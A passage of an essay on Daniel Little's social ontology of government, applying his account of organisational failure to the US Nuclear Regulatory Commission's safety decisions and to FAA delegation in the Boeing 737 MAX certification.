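# Daniel Little's A New Social Ontology of Government and the regulation of technological risk

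## What the book says government is and why it fails

Daniel Little is an American philosopher of social science who teaches sociology and public policy at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and philosophy at its Dearborn campus. He tries out many of the ideas for his books on his long-running blog, Understanding Society. In July 2020 Palgrave published his *A New Social Ontology of Government: Consent, Coordination, and Authority*, a book of fewer than 200 pages about what government consists of and why it so often fails to do what its leaders intend.

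Social ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist in the social world and what they consist of. Little (2020) defends this study in *A New Social Ontology of Government*: "Bad ontology breeds bad science." Someone who pictures government as a single person with a will and a plan will look for the causes of its failures in the wrong place.

The book has ten chapters. The first four are the most philosophical. They give an overview and then cover scientific realism (the view that well-confirmed theories describe real things behind what we observe), how social wholes are composed, and theories borrowed mostly from sociology. Chapter 5 deals with institutions, norms and networks, and chapter 6 with organisational failure. The remaining chapters cover electoral democracy, the tasks of government and governments as regulators, followed by a short conclusion.

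### From people to a network

Little calls his approach to government actor-centred, meaning that it explains an institution through the people in its roles. Everyone in government, from a cabinet secretary to the clerk who takes complaints, has their own beliefs, interests, loyalties and relationships. Officials are "not robots", he writes, and the rules of a post never fully determine what the person in it will do.

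These people work in large organisations. Little gives the Environmental Protection Agency a workforce of over 14,000, the Department of Justice over 110,000, and the Department of Homeland Security 229,000, spread over more than a dozen sub-agencies. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he counts as small, has 3,800. Nobody designed the whole system. Jurisdictions developed at different times for different reasons, and Little compares the result to a quilt. An organisation chart misses many of the ties between offices.

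The organisations also have different goals. Little's example is the US Department of Commerce, which promotes exports of American technology, including nuclear power technology. Other agencies, and another part of the Commerce Department itself, are responsible for limiting the spread of technologies with military uses. An official who promotes exports and an official who restricts them can get in each other's way even when both do their jobs properly.

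Little thinks no one at the top could sort this out. The President has authority over the cabinet secretaries, and Congress writes the laws that direct and limit the departments, but he finds it impossible to imagine a "master executive" who could adjust every department's work to produce the best overall result. People at the top can only keep repairing the worst clashes one at a time, without ever finishing, through measures such as a new policy or a memorandum of understanding between two agencies.

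So authority is real but limited, and coordination is something officials have to keep achieving. Consent involves the public, because voters in a democracy are supposed to supply the purposes that officials pursue. The book's seventh chapter, *Electoral Democracy* (Little, 2020), gives reasons why government action still departs from the public good. Lobbyists and corporations influence legislation and regulation, incumbents manipulate the electoral process, outsiders interfere in elections over the internet, and the insiders who press their case on government have far more resources than the public. Citizens meanwhile grow disaffected as their economic opportunities decline, and populist parties have an interest in deepening the division. Together with the rest of the book's argument, this means that a public purpose can be distorted both when policy is made and when officials carry it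 out.

Little borrows much of his framework, including three ways of looking at an organisation that he takes from *Organizations and Organizing*, a textbook by the sociologists Richard Scott and Gerald Davis. An organisation can be seen as a rational instrument for reaching stated goals, as a natural system whose members also pursue their own interests and the organisation's survival, or as an open system that its surroundings constantly shape. He leans towards the second and third. In Understanding Society's *Organizations as open systems* (2019), written while he was working on these questions, he stresses Scott and Davis's point that an organisation's announced goals often differ from those that govern its members' behaviour.

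Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam, also sociologists, supply the idea of a strategic action field, an arena in which people form coalitions and compete for position under partly shared rules. Understanding Society's *Strategic action fields* (2012) explains that, in their view, students of organisations and students of social movements both study collective strategic action. Little's example in the book is the struggle between the FBI and local police over jurisdiction. He takes the idea of an assemblage, a whole whose parts could have come together differently, from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. DeLanda's contribution seems the least essential of the three, since the quilt already makes the point.

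### Whether people are enough

Brian Epstein, by contrast, argued in *The Ant Trap* (2015) that the social sciences' picture of their subject is far too centred on people. He rejects ontological individualism, the view that social things consist only of the actions and thoughts of individuals. For example, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court do not determine its powers, its membership or even its existence, so someone could know everything about them and still know very little about the Court.

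Epstein separates two relations that individualists tend to treat as one. Some facts *ground* a social fact by helping to make it true. For example, the fact that Bob and Jane ran down Howe Street partly grounds the fact that the mob ran down Howe Street. Other facts *anchor* a social fact by setting up the rules for what counts as a fact of that kind. When a court rules, the votes of five justices ground the ruling, and whatever established the rule that five votes make a ruling anchors it.

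Little replied in *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics* (Understanding Society, 2017), three years before his own book came out. He praised the precision of Epstein's concepts but doubted that they would help anyone explain a strike, a rebellion or a failing organisation. He argued that a few commonsense claims are enough for that: people have mental pictures of their world, mixed motives and relationships; institutions shape people; and institutions exist in people's thoughts, actions and artefacts.

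This answers a question about usefulness but mostly leaves the metaphysical question unaddressed. Little could have added that the framers, senators, lawyers and citizens who fix the Court's powers are people too, even though they aren't among its nine justices. Part of Epstein's objection still holds as practical advice, because an account of a regulator that covers only its own staff will miss the statute it works under and the legislators who set its budget. Little mostly avoids that mistake by describing a network with influential outsiders, though the label "actor-centred" encourages it.

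In Understanding Society's *Is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology* (2023), Little wrote that he was "no longer entirely confident" in ontological individualism, the doctrine underlying the book. He argued that individuals do not come before society in time, causation or explanation, because communities and institutions form them from childhood. Institutions do not come before individuals either, because they work only through what people think and do, and people change them. He concluded that neither individualism nor its opposite, holism, was adequate, and that he could not think of a good name for a view that would be. This seems to affect the book's argument only slightly, since *Concluding Observations* (Little, 2020) had already described the actors in government as "socially-constituted".

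Little holds that claims about what the social world contains are claims about reality, but fallible ones that belong to science. He argues this in *Social Ontology De-dramatized* (2021), a reply to the philosopher Richard Lauer, who had asked whether social ontology comes before the methods of social science. Preuth (2020), in a guest post on Little's blog, quotes him calling such claims "fundamentally a posteriori and corrigible", meaning that they rest on experience and can be corrected by it. Ludwig (2026), reviewing Epstein's 2025 book *Social Ontology*, reports that Epstein takes the field to begin from questions of the form "What is X?" Little asks that about government too, but he wants an answer that helps explain why agencies fail, so the record of their failures is a fair test of it.

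### In what sense a government can intend something

People say that Washington wants or fears something, or has made up its mind, and Little accepts some of this talk. He follows Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with something like beliefs and aims and the ability to act on them.

An invented case shows why organisation matters. Three board members must decide whether a plant's cooling is adequate, whether its containment is adequate, and whether both are, which is the condition for a licence. The first member thinks both are adequate, the second accepts only the cooling, and the third accepts only the containment. A majority therefore finds the cooling adequate, and a majority finds the containment adequate, but the members vote two to one that the plant does not meet both conditions. The board's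 decisions contradict each other even though each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit conclude that a group which wants to hold coherent views needs procedures for reaching them, and cannot just count its members' opinions on each question.

Little accepts group agency along these lines. In *A new social ontology of government*, the Understanding Society post that announced the book, he adds that this agency depends on the organised activities and plans of the people in the various units. Since those plans conflict and the units are poorly connected, he expects governments and other very large organisations to be "myopic and unsteady". An earlier post, *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), compares them with a human thinker. A person can at least try to follow the evidence, but in an organisation people with a stake in the outcome keep distorting its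 beliefs, intentions and actions, and the organisation has little ability to apply rational standards to them.

Little applies this to blame in Understanding Society's *Mistakes by organizations* (2023), which cites the book. In 1964 Jim Marshall, a defensive player for the Minnesota Vikings, picked up a loose ball and ran it into the wrong end zone. Little contrasts this individual miscalculation with the Ford Pinto. He says the top executive never intended to release a car with a dangerous design, but each unit acted more or less sensibly and the combined result was a hazard. He grants that leaders sometimes miscalculate, as Lyndon Johnson did about Ho Chi Minh. But he thinks the more interesting failures have another source, and that telling an organisation to be more careful is useless.

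The Pinto is an awkward example. In 1978 a California jury awarded punitive damages against Ford after hearing evidence that managers knew the fuel system was weak. Explaining a failure by loose connections between parts of an organization can excuse people who knew what they were doing, and it takes documents from the case, not just the general theory, to determine whether they knew.

### How an order weakens

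In Chapter 6, Little develops his ontology into a theory of government failure. He describes agencies as loosely linked groups of people with varied interests, whom the central executive controls only imperfectly, and works through three consequences.

The first is the principal-agent problem. When someone (the agent) acts on behalf of you (the principal), it is hard to get them to pursue your goals if their interests or knowledge differ from yours. *Principal Agent Problems*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, attributes to this problem the seemingly contradictory complaints that bureaucracies are out of control and that they are wasteful. The problem recurs throughout government because an order passes through a chain of people, each of whom is agent to the person above and principal to the person below.

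Little gives a good miniature in Understanding Society's *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022). Suppose Stalin decrees ten million toasters for 1935.

1. The ministry for small appliances turns the decree into plans for each region. It has few staff and cannot check what the regions are able to produce.
2. The regional offices, which know more than the ministry does, bargain for easy targets.
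3. A plant director who is short of parts builds toasters with one slot because they cost less, or takes workers off another product, or lies about the figures.
4. The ministry reports success. Some of the toasters do not work.

The toaster example is invented, but Little was discussing work by the economic historians Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich, who found this sort of manoeuvring in Soviet archives from the 1930s to the 1950s. Managers exploited information their superiors lacked. Harsher punishment made things worse in one respect, since it gave managers more reason to hide the truth and strike private deals with one another. This supports Little more strongly than another American example would, because if Stalin's commissars could not get orders carried out as written, the Environmental Protection Agency's failures are unlikely to come from a lack of severity. The comparison has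 limits, though, because Soviet managers worked without a free press or independent courts, both of which can bring bad news to leaders' attention.

Little's second mechanism is loose coupling, a connection between parts of an organisation weak enough that each can act without the others following. In chapter 6 he applies it to agencies that have to work together. One agency may learn something that another never hears about, or hears about but doesn't act on because it has other priorities. The organisational theorist Karl Weick made the term famous with a study of schools, and he did not mean it as a criticism. In *Loose Coupling*, a later look back at that work, Weick (1988) links loose ties to self-determination, local adaptation and innovation. For example, a field office that can act on its own can respond to a local problem before headquarters understands it. Little dwells much more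 on the drawbacks, but tightening every connection in government would probably sacrifice these benefits.

The third is conflict of interest, which arises when an official's private stake, or loyalty to another body, competes with the duties of the post. A post on Understanding Society begins with the observation that virtually every profession faces this possibility. Unlike in the toaster problem, the official may know exactly what the principal wants and be fully able to do it, but still have a reason not to.

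In chapter 6, Little reviews methods of internal control and compliance that a government can use to address these problems. In an earlier post on his blog Understanding Society, *Exercising government's will*, he lists internal audit and discipline, training and communication to bring intermediate officials into line, and periodic purges of those who will not conform. He also warns that outsiders act strategically too, so a company facing inspection can try to influence the legislators who oversee the inspectors. In the 2023 post on mistakes, he adds redundancy and better training, and mentions accidents at nuclear fuel plants where nobody had taught the workers that the shape of a vessel affects whether the liquid in it starts a chain reaction.

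Training of that kind is cheap and clearly worthwhile. Audit is harder to assess, because auditors are also agents, with their own careers and friends. *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013) objects more broadly, describing transparency and accountability as "nice words for monitoring and punishing" and warning that people who think only in principal-agent terms can miss the real sources of trouble in a public agency. This objection applies less to Little than to most, because he treats the principal-agent problem as one mechanism among several.

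### Accidents nobody chose

This view of failure draws on two older books, both of which Little names in announcing his own. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies are dangerous because their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are so tightly coupled that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called a serious accident in such a system "normal" because the design will eventually produce one, however careful the staff.

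Perrow blames tight coupling, mainly among a plant's pumps and valves, while Little blames loose coupling among the people and offices responsible for the plant, so their accounts don't conflict. The worst arrangement may well combine the two, with a plant that can fail in minutes and supervising organisations that take months to share information. Perrow also casts doubt on redundancy, one of Little's remedies, because each backup device adds to the complexity that operators have to understand.

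Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. The rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, found a reason to accept it, and went ahead with the next flight. Each safe return made the damage easier to accept the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The principal-agent problem fits this case poorly, because these people were mostly following NASA's procedures and nobody was pursuing a private goal against a superior's wishes. Their shared sense of what counted as safe had shifted. Little's theory can accommodate this because his actors have mental frameworks as well as interests, which is a reason to prefer it to a theory that deals only in incentives.

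### Why failures last

Little distinguishes a failure from a dysfunction, which comes from an organisation's design or culture and so tends to recur. In Understanding Society's *Organizational dysfunction* (2017), he treats the Tylenol poisonings of 1982 as a failure but not a dysfunction, because somebody outside the company tampered with its capsules. He sets a fairly demanding standard for regulators in Understanding Society's *Organizations and dysfunction* (2019). An agency fails when it flagrantly and avoidably does not prevent a serious harm, and it is dysfunctional if it protects the public less well than it could.

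Dysfunctions can persist in an organisation even when everyone can see them. Sometimes the organisation is too complex and too loosely coupled for any manager to fix it thoroughly. Sometimes the dysfunction benefits somebody, as when a chemical plant's owners save money by not employing a senior safety officer, which puts the plant's neighbours at risk. Little suggests that a failure can be corrected only if somebody influential sees it, somebody can trace it to a feature of the organisation, and the powerful people involved gain from fixing it. Soviet collective farming met the first two conditions for decades but never the third, because the public had no hold over the officials who ran it.

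Regulation is prone to the same trouble, because the benefits of a strict regulator are spread thinly over millions of people while the costs fall on a few firms with lobbyists. The extreme result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Little's book includes capture among the dysfunctions of government, and he says that industry, interest groups and advocacy organisations can all capture a regulator. Perrow, whom Little quotes in the 2017 post, gives the example of Japan before the Fukushima accident, where the office responsible for nuclear safety answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

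An agency can also fail without outside influence if it lacks capacity. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, money, expertise and legal powers. The Soviet planning offices in Gregory and Markevich's account had so few staff that they could hardly have supervised their factories even if every manager had been honest. A captured regulator and an under-resourced one can look much the same from outside, since in both cases the inspections do not happen. They need different remedies, because more money will not free an agency from the industry it serves, and an agency that cannot afford enough inspectors will still lack them under stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The two problems can also occur together, when an industry that cannot win over the inspectors persuades legislators to cut their number.

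## The US nuclear regulator: expert advice and industry pressure

Chapter 9 of Little's book is titled *Governments as Regulators*. His closing chapter lists regulation among the main activities of government's network of organisations, along with gathering information, setting priorities, and writing and enforcing policy. A safety regulator has to do all of these for machines it does not own. Its staff must work out how a plant might fail, write rules to prevent it, and get the company to comply even when it does not want to pay to do so.

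The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American power reactors. In his opening chapter, Little says it has "a very important and complex charge". Five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on its rules. Career engineers and scientists advise them, and Congress controls its budget. Little makes his detailed case against the NRC on his blog.

### After Fukushima

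Engineers design a reactor to survive a list of specified events, called its design basis, such as a flood up to a certain height. In March 2011 a tsunami far higher than the one in its design basis hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC then set up a task force, which made twelve recommendations. The first was to rework the rules to require owners to plan for accidents beyond the design basis. The members expected the other recommendations to follow easily from that one, and thought that without it each would get stuck in separate arguments about equipment, maintenance and training.

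Later in 2011 a majority of the commissioners told the staff to postpone the first recommendation and work on the rest. In *Testing the NRC*, Little takes this history from a book by David Lochbaum, Edwin Lyman and Susan Stranahan, published with the support of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They argue that the postponement settled the matter, and that the NRC had abandoned a similar reform nearly thirty years earlier.

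A second dispute was about whether to require filters on reactor vents. In an accident, operators of a boiling-water reactor may have to release gas from the containment building to keep it from bursting, and a filter on the vent would catch much of the radioactive material. A filter cost about $15 million, which Lochbaum and his co-authors compared with tens of billions of dollars' worth of contaminated land. The industry replied that portable emergency equipment would reduce releases more effectively. In March 2013 the commissioners voted 3–2 to delay a filter requirement and asked the staff to look at alternatives. They had already ordered more reliable vents in 2012, after the Fukushima accident.

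Lochbaum and his co-authors think well of the NRC's technical staff but doubt the commissioners' willingness to adopt costly measures that the industry opposes. The commissioners had the task force's advice and decided against it, so this isn't really a case of loose coupling. In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), Little suggests that the NRC might do better with a more direct connection between its scientists, inspectors and commissioners, but better communication would probably not have changed this result.

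Little offers four causes. The first is the industry's political power, which in Japan let the owner of Fukushima influence the assumptions about earthquakes and tsunamis used in building the plant. The second is pressure to produce electricity, which he thinks also influenced the Soviet decisions that led to Chernobyl. The NRC also depends on Congress, whose members are open to lobbying. And many nuclear professionals are complacent because they believe engineers have solved the safety problem and the public's fear is irrational.

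The evidence is strongest for the NRC's dependence on Congress. In Perrow's account, which Little quotes, critical press coverage pushed the NRC into tougher inspections. Senator Pete Domenici, who headed the subcommittee that controlled the agency's budget, then commissioned a study from a consulting group that the industry also used. He went on to declare that the NRC could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees. The tougher inspections ended soon afterwards. Lochbaum concluded, "The NRC is as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be." Complacency is much harder to establish, because an engineer who thinks the public exaggerates the danger may be right.

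Most of this evidence comes from the NRC's critics. The votes are a matter of record, but they don't show whether a commissioner gave in to lobbying or sincerely preferred portable pumps. Trisolini, a law professor, offers a rival explanation. She studied the same failures through commissioners' voting comments, staff papers and licensing decisions. She found that states, localities, nonprofits and even licensing boards had tried for years to raise hazards such as flooding and fires in spent-fuel pools, but the NRC's own procedures impeded them and the courts deferred to the agency. If she is right, stricter judges could improve the NRC even if Congress stayed friendly to the industry.

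Little sees some counterweights to industry pressure. The public can demand safety, but its attention is local and brief. Long Islanders fought hard against the Shoreham nuclear plant, for example, while people in Chicago and Dallas didn't mobilise. He has more hope for advocacy groups, which can keep working on an issue for years, and for investigative reporters.

### Measuring how well people run a plant

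Little's other main complaint is that the NRC can't properly assess management. This has a lot to do with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines component failure rates to estimate how likely an accident is. The NRC calls the method one of its most powerful tools.

In a hypothetical plant, the main cooling pump stops once every ten years, and each of the two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in a given year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Analysts repeat this calculation for every path to an accident they can identify, then add up the results. In 1975 the NRC's first big study of this kind, WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

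Now suppose that one badly supervised crew maintains both backups. If the first fails because of the crew's mistake, the second may well have the same fault. If the second then fails one time in ten, the chance of losing all three pumps rises to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, although the components are the same. To include this in the model, an analyst needs to know how much poor supervision raises the failure rate, and there is no obvious way to measure that.

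In June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its main and backup feedwater pumps together. *Your Book Review*, a review of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, describes how the operators had to run down to locked basement rooms, one throwing the key ring ahead to a faster colleague, and restart the pumps by hand.

Little's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* draws on the work of Wellock, the NRC's official historian. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC knew that bad management could cause accidents. But it had long held that it should regulate plants, not people. Its officials feared that a company whose managers took orders from Washington would stop feeling responsible for safety. In the mid-1980s the NRC left much of the problem to the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Valerie Barnes, an NRC psychologist, recalled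 that her engineering colleagues dismissed her discipline as "fluffy".

In 1988 a National Academies panel urged more research on whether plant organisations could quickly prevent, detect and react to threats to safety. The NRC paid Brookhaven National Laboratory to look for a way to study this. In *Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability* (1991), Haber, O'Brien and colleagues tested three methods: tracing how work moved through a plant, following managers and coding their behaviour, and giving employees a questionnaire about the plant's culture. Their first trial, at a fossil-fuel plant, showed that the coding scheme missed some of what managers did, so they revised it before going to a nuclear plant.

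The results were promising. People in the same job behaved almost identically, which suggested that the method was measuring the job and not just personalities. Workers in different units disagreed about how much hazard they faced but gave safety the same importance. The team identified five factors that might affect safety: communication, culture, decision-making, standardisation and management attention. But it used hypothetical data to show how a risk assessment could include them. Because the study covered only one nuclear plant, it couldn't show that better-managed plants have fewer accidents.

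The NRC gave up this line of research in the mid-1990s. The assessments were expensive and intrusive, operators fought them, and researchers had trouble finding correlations between the organisational factors and plants' safety records. The NRC then adopted an oversight process based on numerical indicators. Little blames a mistaken belief that only what can be measured counts as knowledge. He has a point, since a good inspector can learn a lot from interviews. But a regulator that penalises a company for bad management has to justify the penalty. The NRC had reasonably asked Brookhaven for techniques that were "consistent, and defensible", and the research hadn't yet produced them.

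In February 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, blamed mismanagement by the operator and lax oversight. The NRC imposed new management requirements on Davis-Besse, but Little says it didn't extend them to other plants, and he calls the agency "currently incapable" of taking organisational risks seriously. This goes too far, because the NRC later revised its general oversight programme to include qualitative judgements about safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger in daily work.

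In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists credits the NRC with repeatedly correcting the culture of plants but faults it for neglecting its own. In an NRC staff survey that the group reported in *Chillin' at the NRC*, only 61% thought employees could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

### One core melt in 3,704 reactor-years

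Little answers the complacent engineers with a statistical estimate from Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), which counted accidents instead of using component failure rates. Their later chapter, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), sets out the method. They counted four core melts in power reactors: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, then Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They left out military and experimental reactors, and treated Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident because they had a common cause. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about 0.00027 core melts per reactor-year, or one per 3,704 reactor-years.

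The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 415 reactors in operation in January 2026. Over ten years they would run for 4,150 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, that gives about 1.1 expected core melts. If accidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.12), or about 67%. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), a German survey by GRS, lists 94 American reactors, for which the same calculation gives about 22%.

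Four accidents are very few to estimate a rate from, so Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which puts the chance of an accident somewhere in the world within ten years between 26% and 94%. The calculation also assumes that every reactor has always had the same risk. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that operators learn from experience, using two lists of accidents and lesser incidents. One list showed no learning, but in the other the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. They complain that the IAEA keeps incident reports public for only twelve months, so they had to rely on lists from a newspaper and an academic.

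Their count also stopped just after an accident, which raises the rate. The IAEA's total has since reached 20,551 reactor-years with no further core melt, so the rate is now four in 20,551, or about one per 5,100 reactor-years, and the ten-year chance falls to roughly 55%. Visualizing Energy, in *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, uses a different definition that gives a higher rate, with ten events involving core damage, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. A core melt is not necessarily a catastrophe, as Three Mile Island showed. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors running.

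Rose and Sweeting's entire interval lies above WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000. But WASH-1400 was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed. The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust the more optimistic risk assessments, but it doesn't show how safe American plants are.

A decision like the one on filters depends heavily on the estimated frequency of core melts. Suppose that a melt would cause $20 billion of damage and that a filter would prevent all of it, an assumption that favors installing one. At one melt per 3,704 reactor-years, the filter is worth $5.4 million a year and pays for itself in about three years. At one per 20,000, it is worth $1 million a year and pays for itself in fifteen years. The lowest estimate that Rose and Sweeting cite from earlier risk assessments is four per million reactor-years.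 At that rate the filter is worth $80,000 a year and would not pay for itself within the reactor's lifetime. A commissioner who trusted the lowest estimate could vote against filters without any pressure from industry.

### The charge that the NRC is too strict

Many of the NRC's critics think it regulates far too much. When a nuclear plant doesn't get built, a coal or gas plant often runs instead, and its pollution kills people. On this view, an unnecessary delay kills people just as an accident does. *Book Review*, another discussion of Wellock's history, quotes the former reactor safety adviser David Okrent: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

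Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, blames the regulator's mandate. In 1974 Congress split the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and made the new NRC responsible only for safety. An official with that mandate gains nothing from approving a good reactor and takes the blame for a bad one. Devanney recalls asking Indonesian regulators to weigh nuclear power against coal and being told that coal's problems were not a nuclear regulator's concern. Devanney also argues that the NRC has a reason to prolong reviews because applicants' fees help fund it. Devanney's reasoning is actor-centred, much like Little's, but leads to the opposite complaint.

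Extra rules may not make nuclear plants safer. In the 1987 article *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky warned that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. Perrow had raised the same doubt about backups, though he was much more pessimistic about nuclear power than Wildavsky.

The argument about deaths from coal seems right to me, but it doesn't show how much of the missing nuclear power is the NRC's fault.

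AIER (2026), a free-market institute, blames overruns and delays on both activist regulation and government subsidies, which it says encouraged too many designs and oversized plants in the 1960s. GRS reports that the developers of six small NuScale reactors in Idaho cancelled them in 2023 because of cost, after the NRC had certified a NuScale design.

Devanney's favourite models also have problems. Japan built some 60 reactors quickly and cheaply while its regulator still answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under the same arrangement, reactor owners falsified reports, and an inspector who found a crack at Fukushima lost his job after reporting it. Mixed duties may not have caused these failures, since Carrigan (2017) challenges the common view that they undermine regulators, but Japan's record is still a weak argument for them.

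The two complaints about the NRC can both be true. It could be too slow with new designs, whose backers have few plants and little influence, and too lenient with existing plants, whose owners have millions of customers and supporters in Congress.

### Congress and the president step in

Congress responded to the second complaint with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties and became law in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also lowered fees for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists.

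President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within a year. He also ordered it to reconsider its model of radiation risk, reorganise and cut staff, and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Reformers were also looking at the agency's culture. That same month the Nuclear Innovation Alliance brought together former commissioners, senior leaders and staff for a workshop that led to Lutz and Cole's *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (2025).

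Some approvals soon followed the order. GRS reports that in June 2025 the NRC found that California's Diablo Canyon plant could run safely for another 20 years, and that in August Michigan's Palisades became the first American plant to return from decommissioning to operating status. Neither is strong evidence of the order's effect, because Diablo Canyon's owner had applied in 2023 and the Palisades restart had also begun earlier.

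These events support Lochbaum's remark that the NRC depends on its political masters, but he was talking about Congress, and here the president intervened directly in an agency that Congress had designed to be independent. That is more control from the top than Little's picture of government without a "master executive" suggests. The NRC's political masters also disagree with each other, since the Act helps it recruit while the order requires it to cut staff. And in calling the NRC "as good a regulator as Congress permits", Lochbaum assumes that a good regulator is a strict one, which supporters of the Act would dispute.

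Political permission isn't enough either. The Brookhaven researchers had NRC funding and access to a working reactor, but they still couldn't link the quality of a plant's management to its risk of an accident. Congress could have protected their research from the industry, but that wouldn't have established the link.

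## Inspection left to the firms: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Morandi Bridge

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft design before American airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA therefore relies on industry more directly than the NRC did when it left plant management to an industry institute. This is delegated regulation, in which the regulated firm, or someone it pays, carries out checks for the regulator.

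Regulators have good reasons to leave some inspection to the firms. The engineers who build a system usually know it best, and many earn more than a government agency can pay. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* gives other American examples, such as slaughterhouse employees who do part of the hog inspection. In aviation, people outside the FAA were doing more than 90% of certification tasks by 2013. Some analysts thought this fairly safe because crashes tend to come soon after the mistake and investigators can trace them to whoever made it, so a manufacturer that skimps on safety should expect to lose money. Boeing did lose more than $20 billion by most counts, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

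### A stronger MCAS and an old safety assessment

Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, some Boeing employees act as authorised representatives of the FAA. They examine part of a design and certify that it meets federal rules. Boeing pays them and their managers want the aircraft finished, so they face a principal-agent problem in which they serve two principals, the FAA and Boeing.

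Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

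The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a strong g-force as well as a high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now set off a system four times as strong, and MCAS could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

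Boeing did not send the FAA a safety assessment covering these changes, according to New York Times reporting that Little quotes in his Understanding Society post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*. Boeing employees did virtually all the analysis of MCAS, and the two FAA employees who reviewed it were fairly unfamiliar with the underlying systems. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments until after the first crash.

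Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, describes an authorised representative who raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, but no rule required it to disclose the test. The pilot considered the delay catastrophic, and federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

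The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on that aircraft the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not mention this in his log, so the next crew never learned of it. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

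Little wrote about the case from press reports before the official investigations had finished. In *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, published on Understanding Society, he concludes that Boeing put cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgement, that mid-level experts had too little power, and that the FAA lacked expertise and deferred to a company with great political influence. Later findings support most of this, but they also point to deceit, which he gave little weight. In January 2021, in a $2.5 billion settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

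### Quiet politics and the act of 2018

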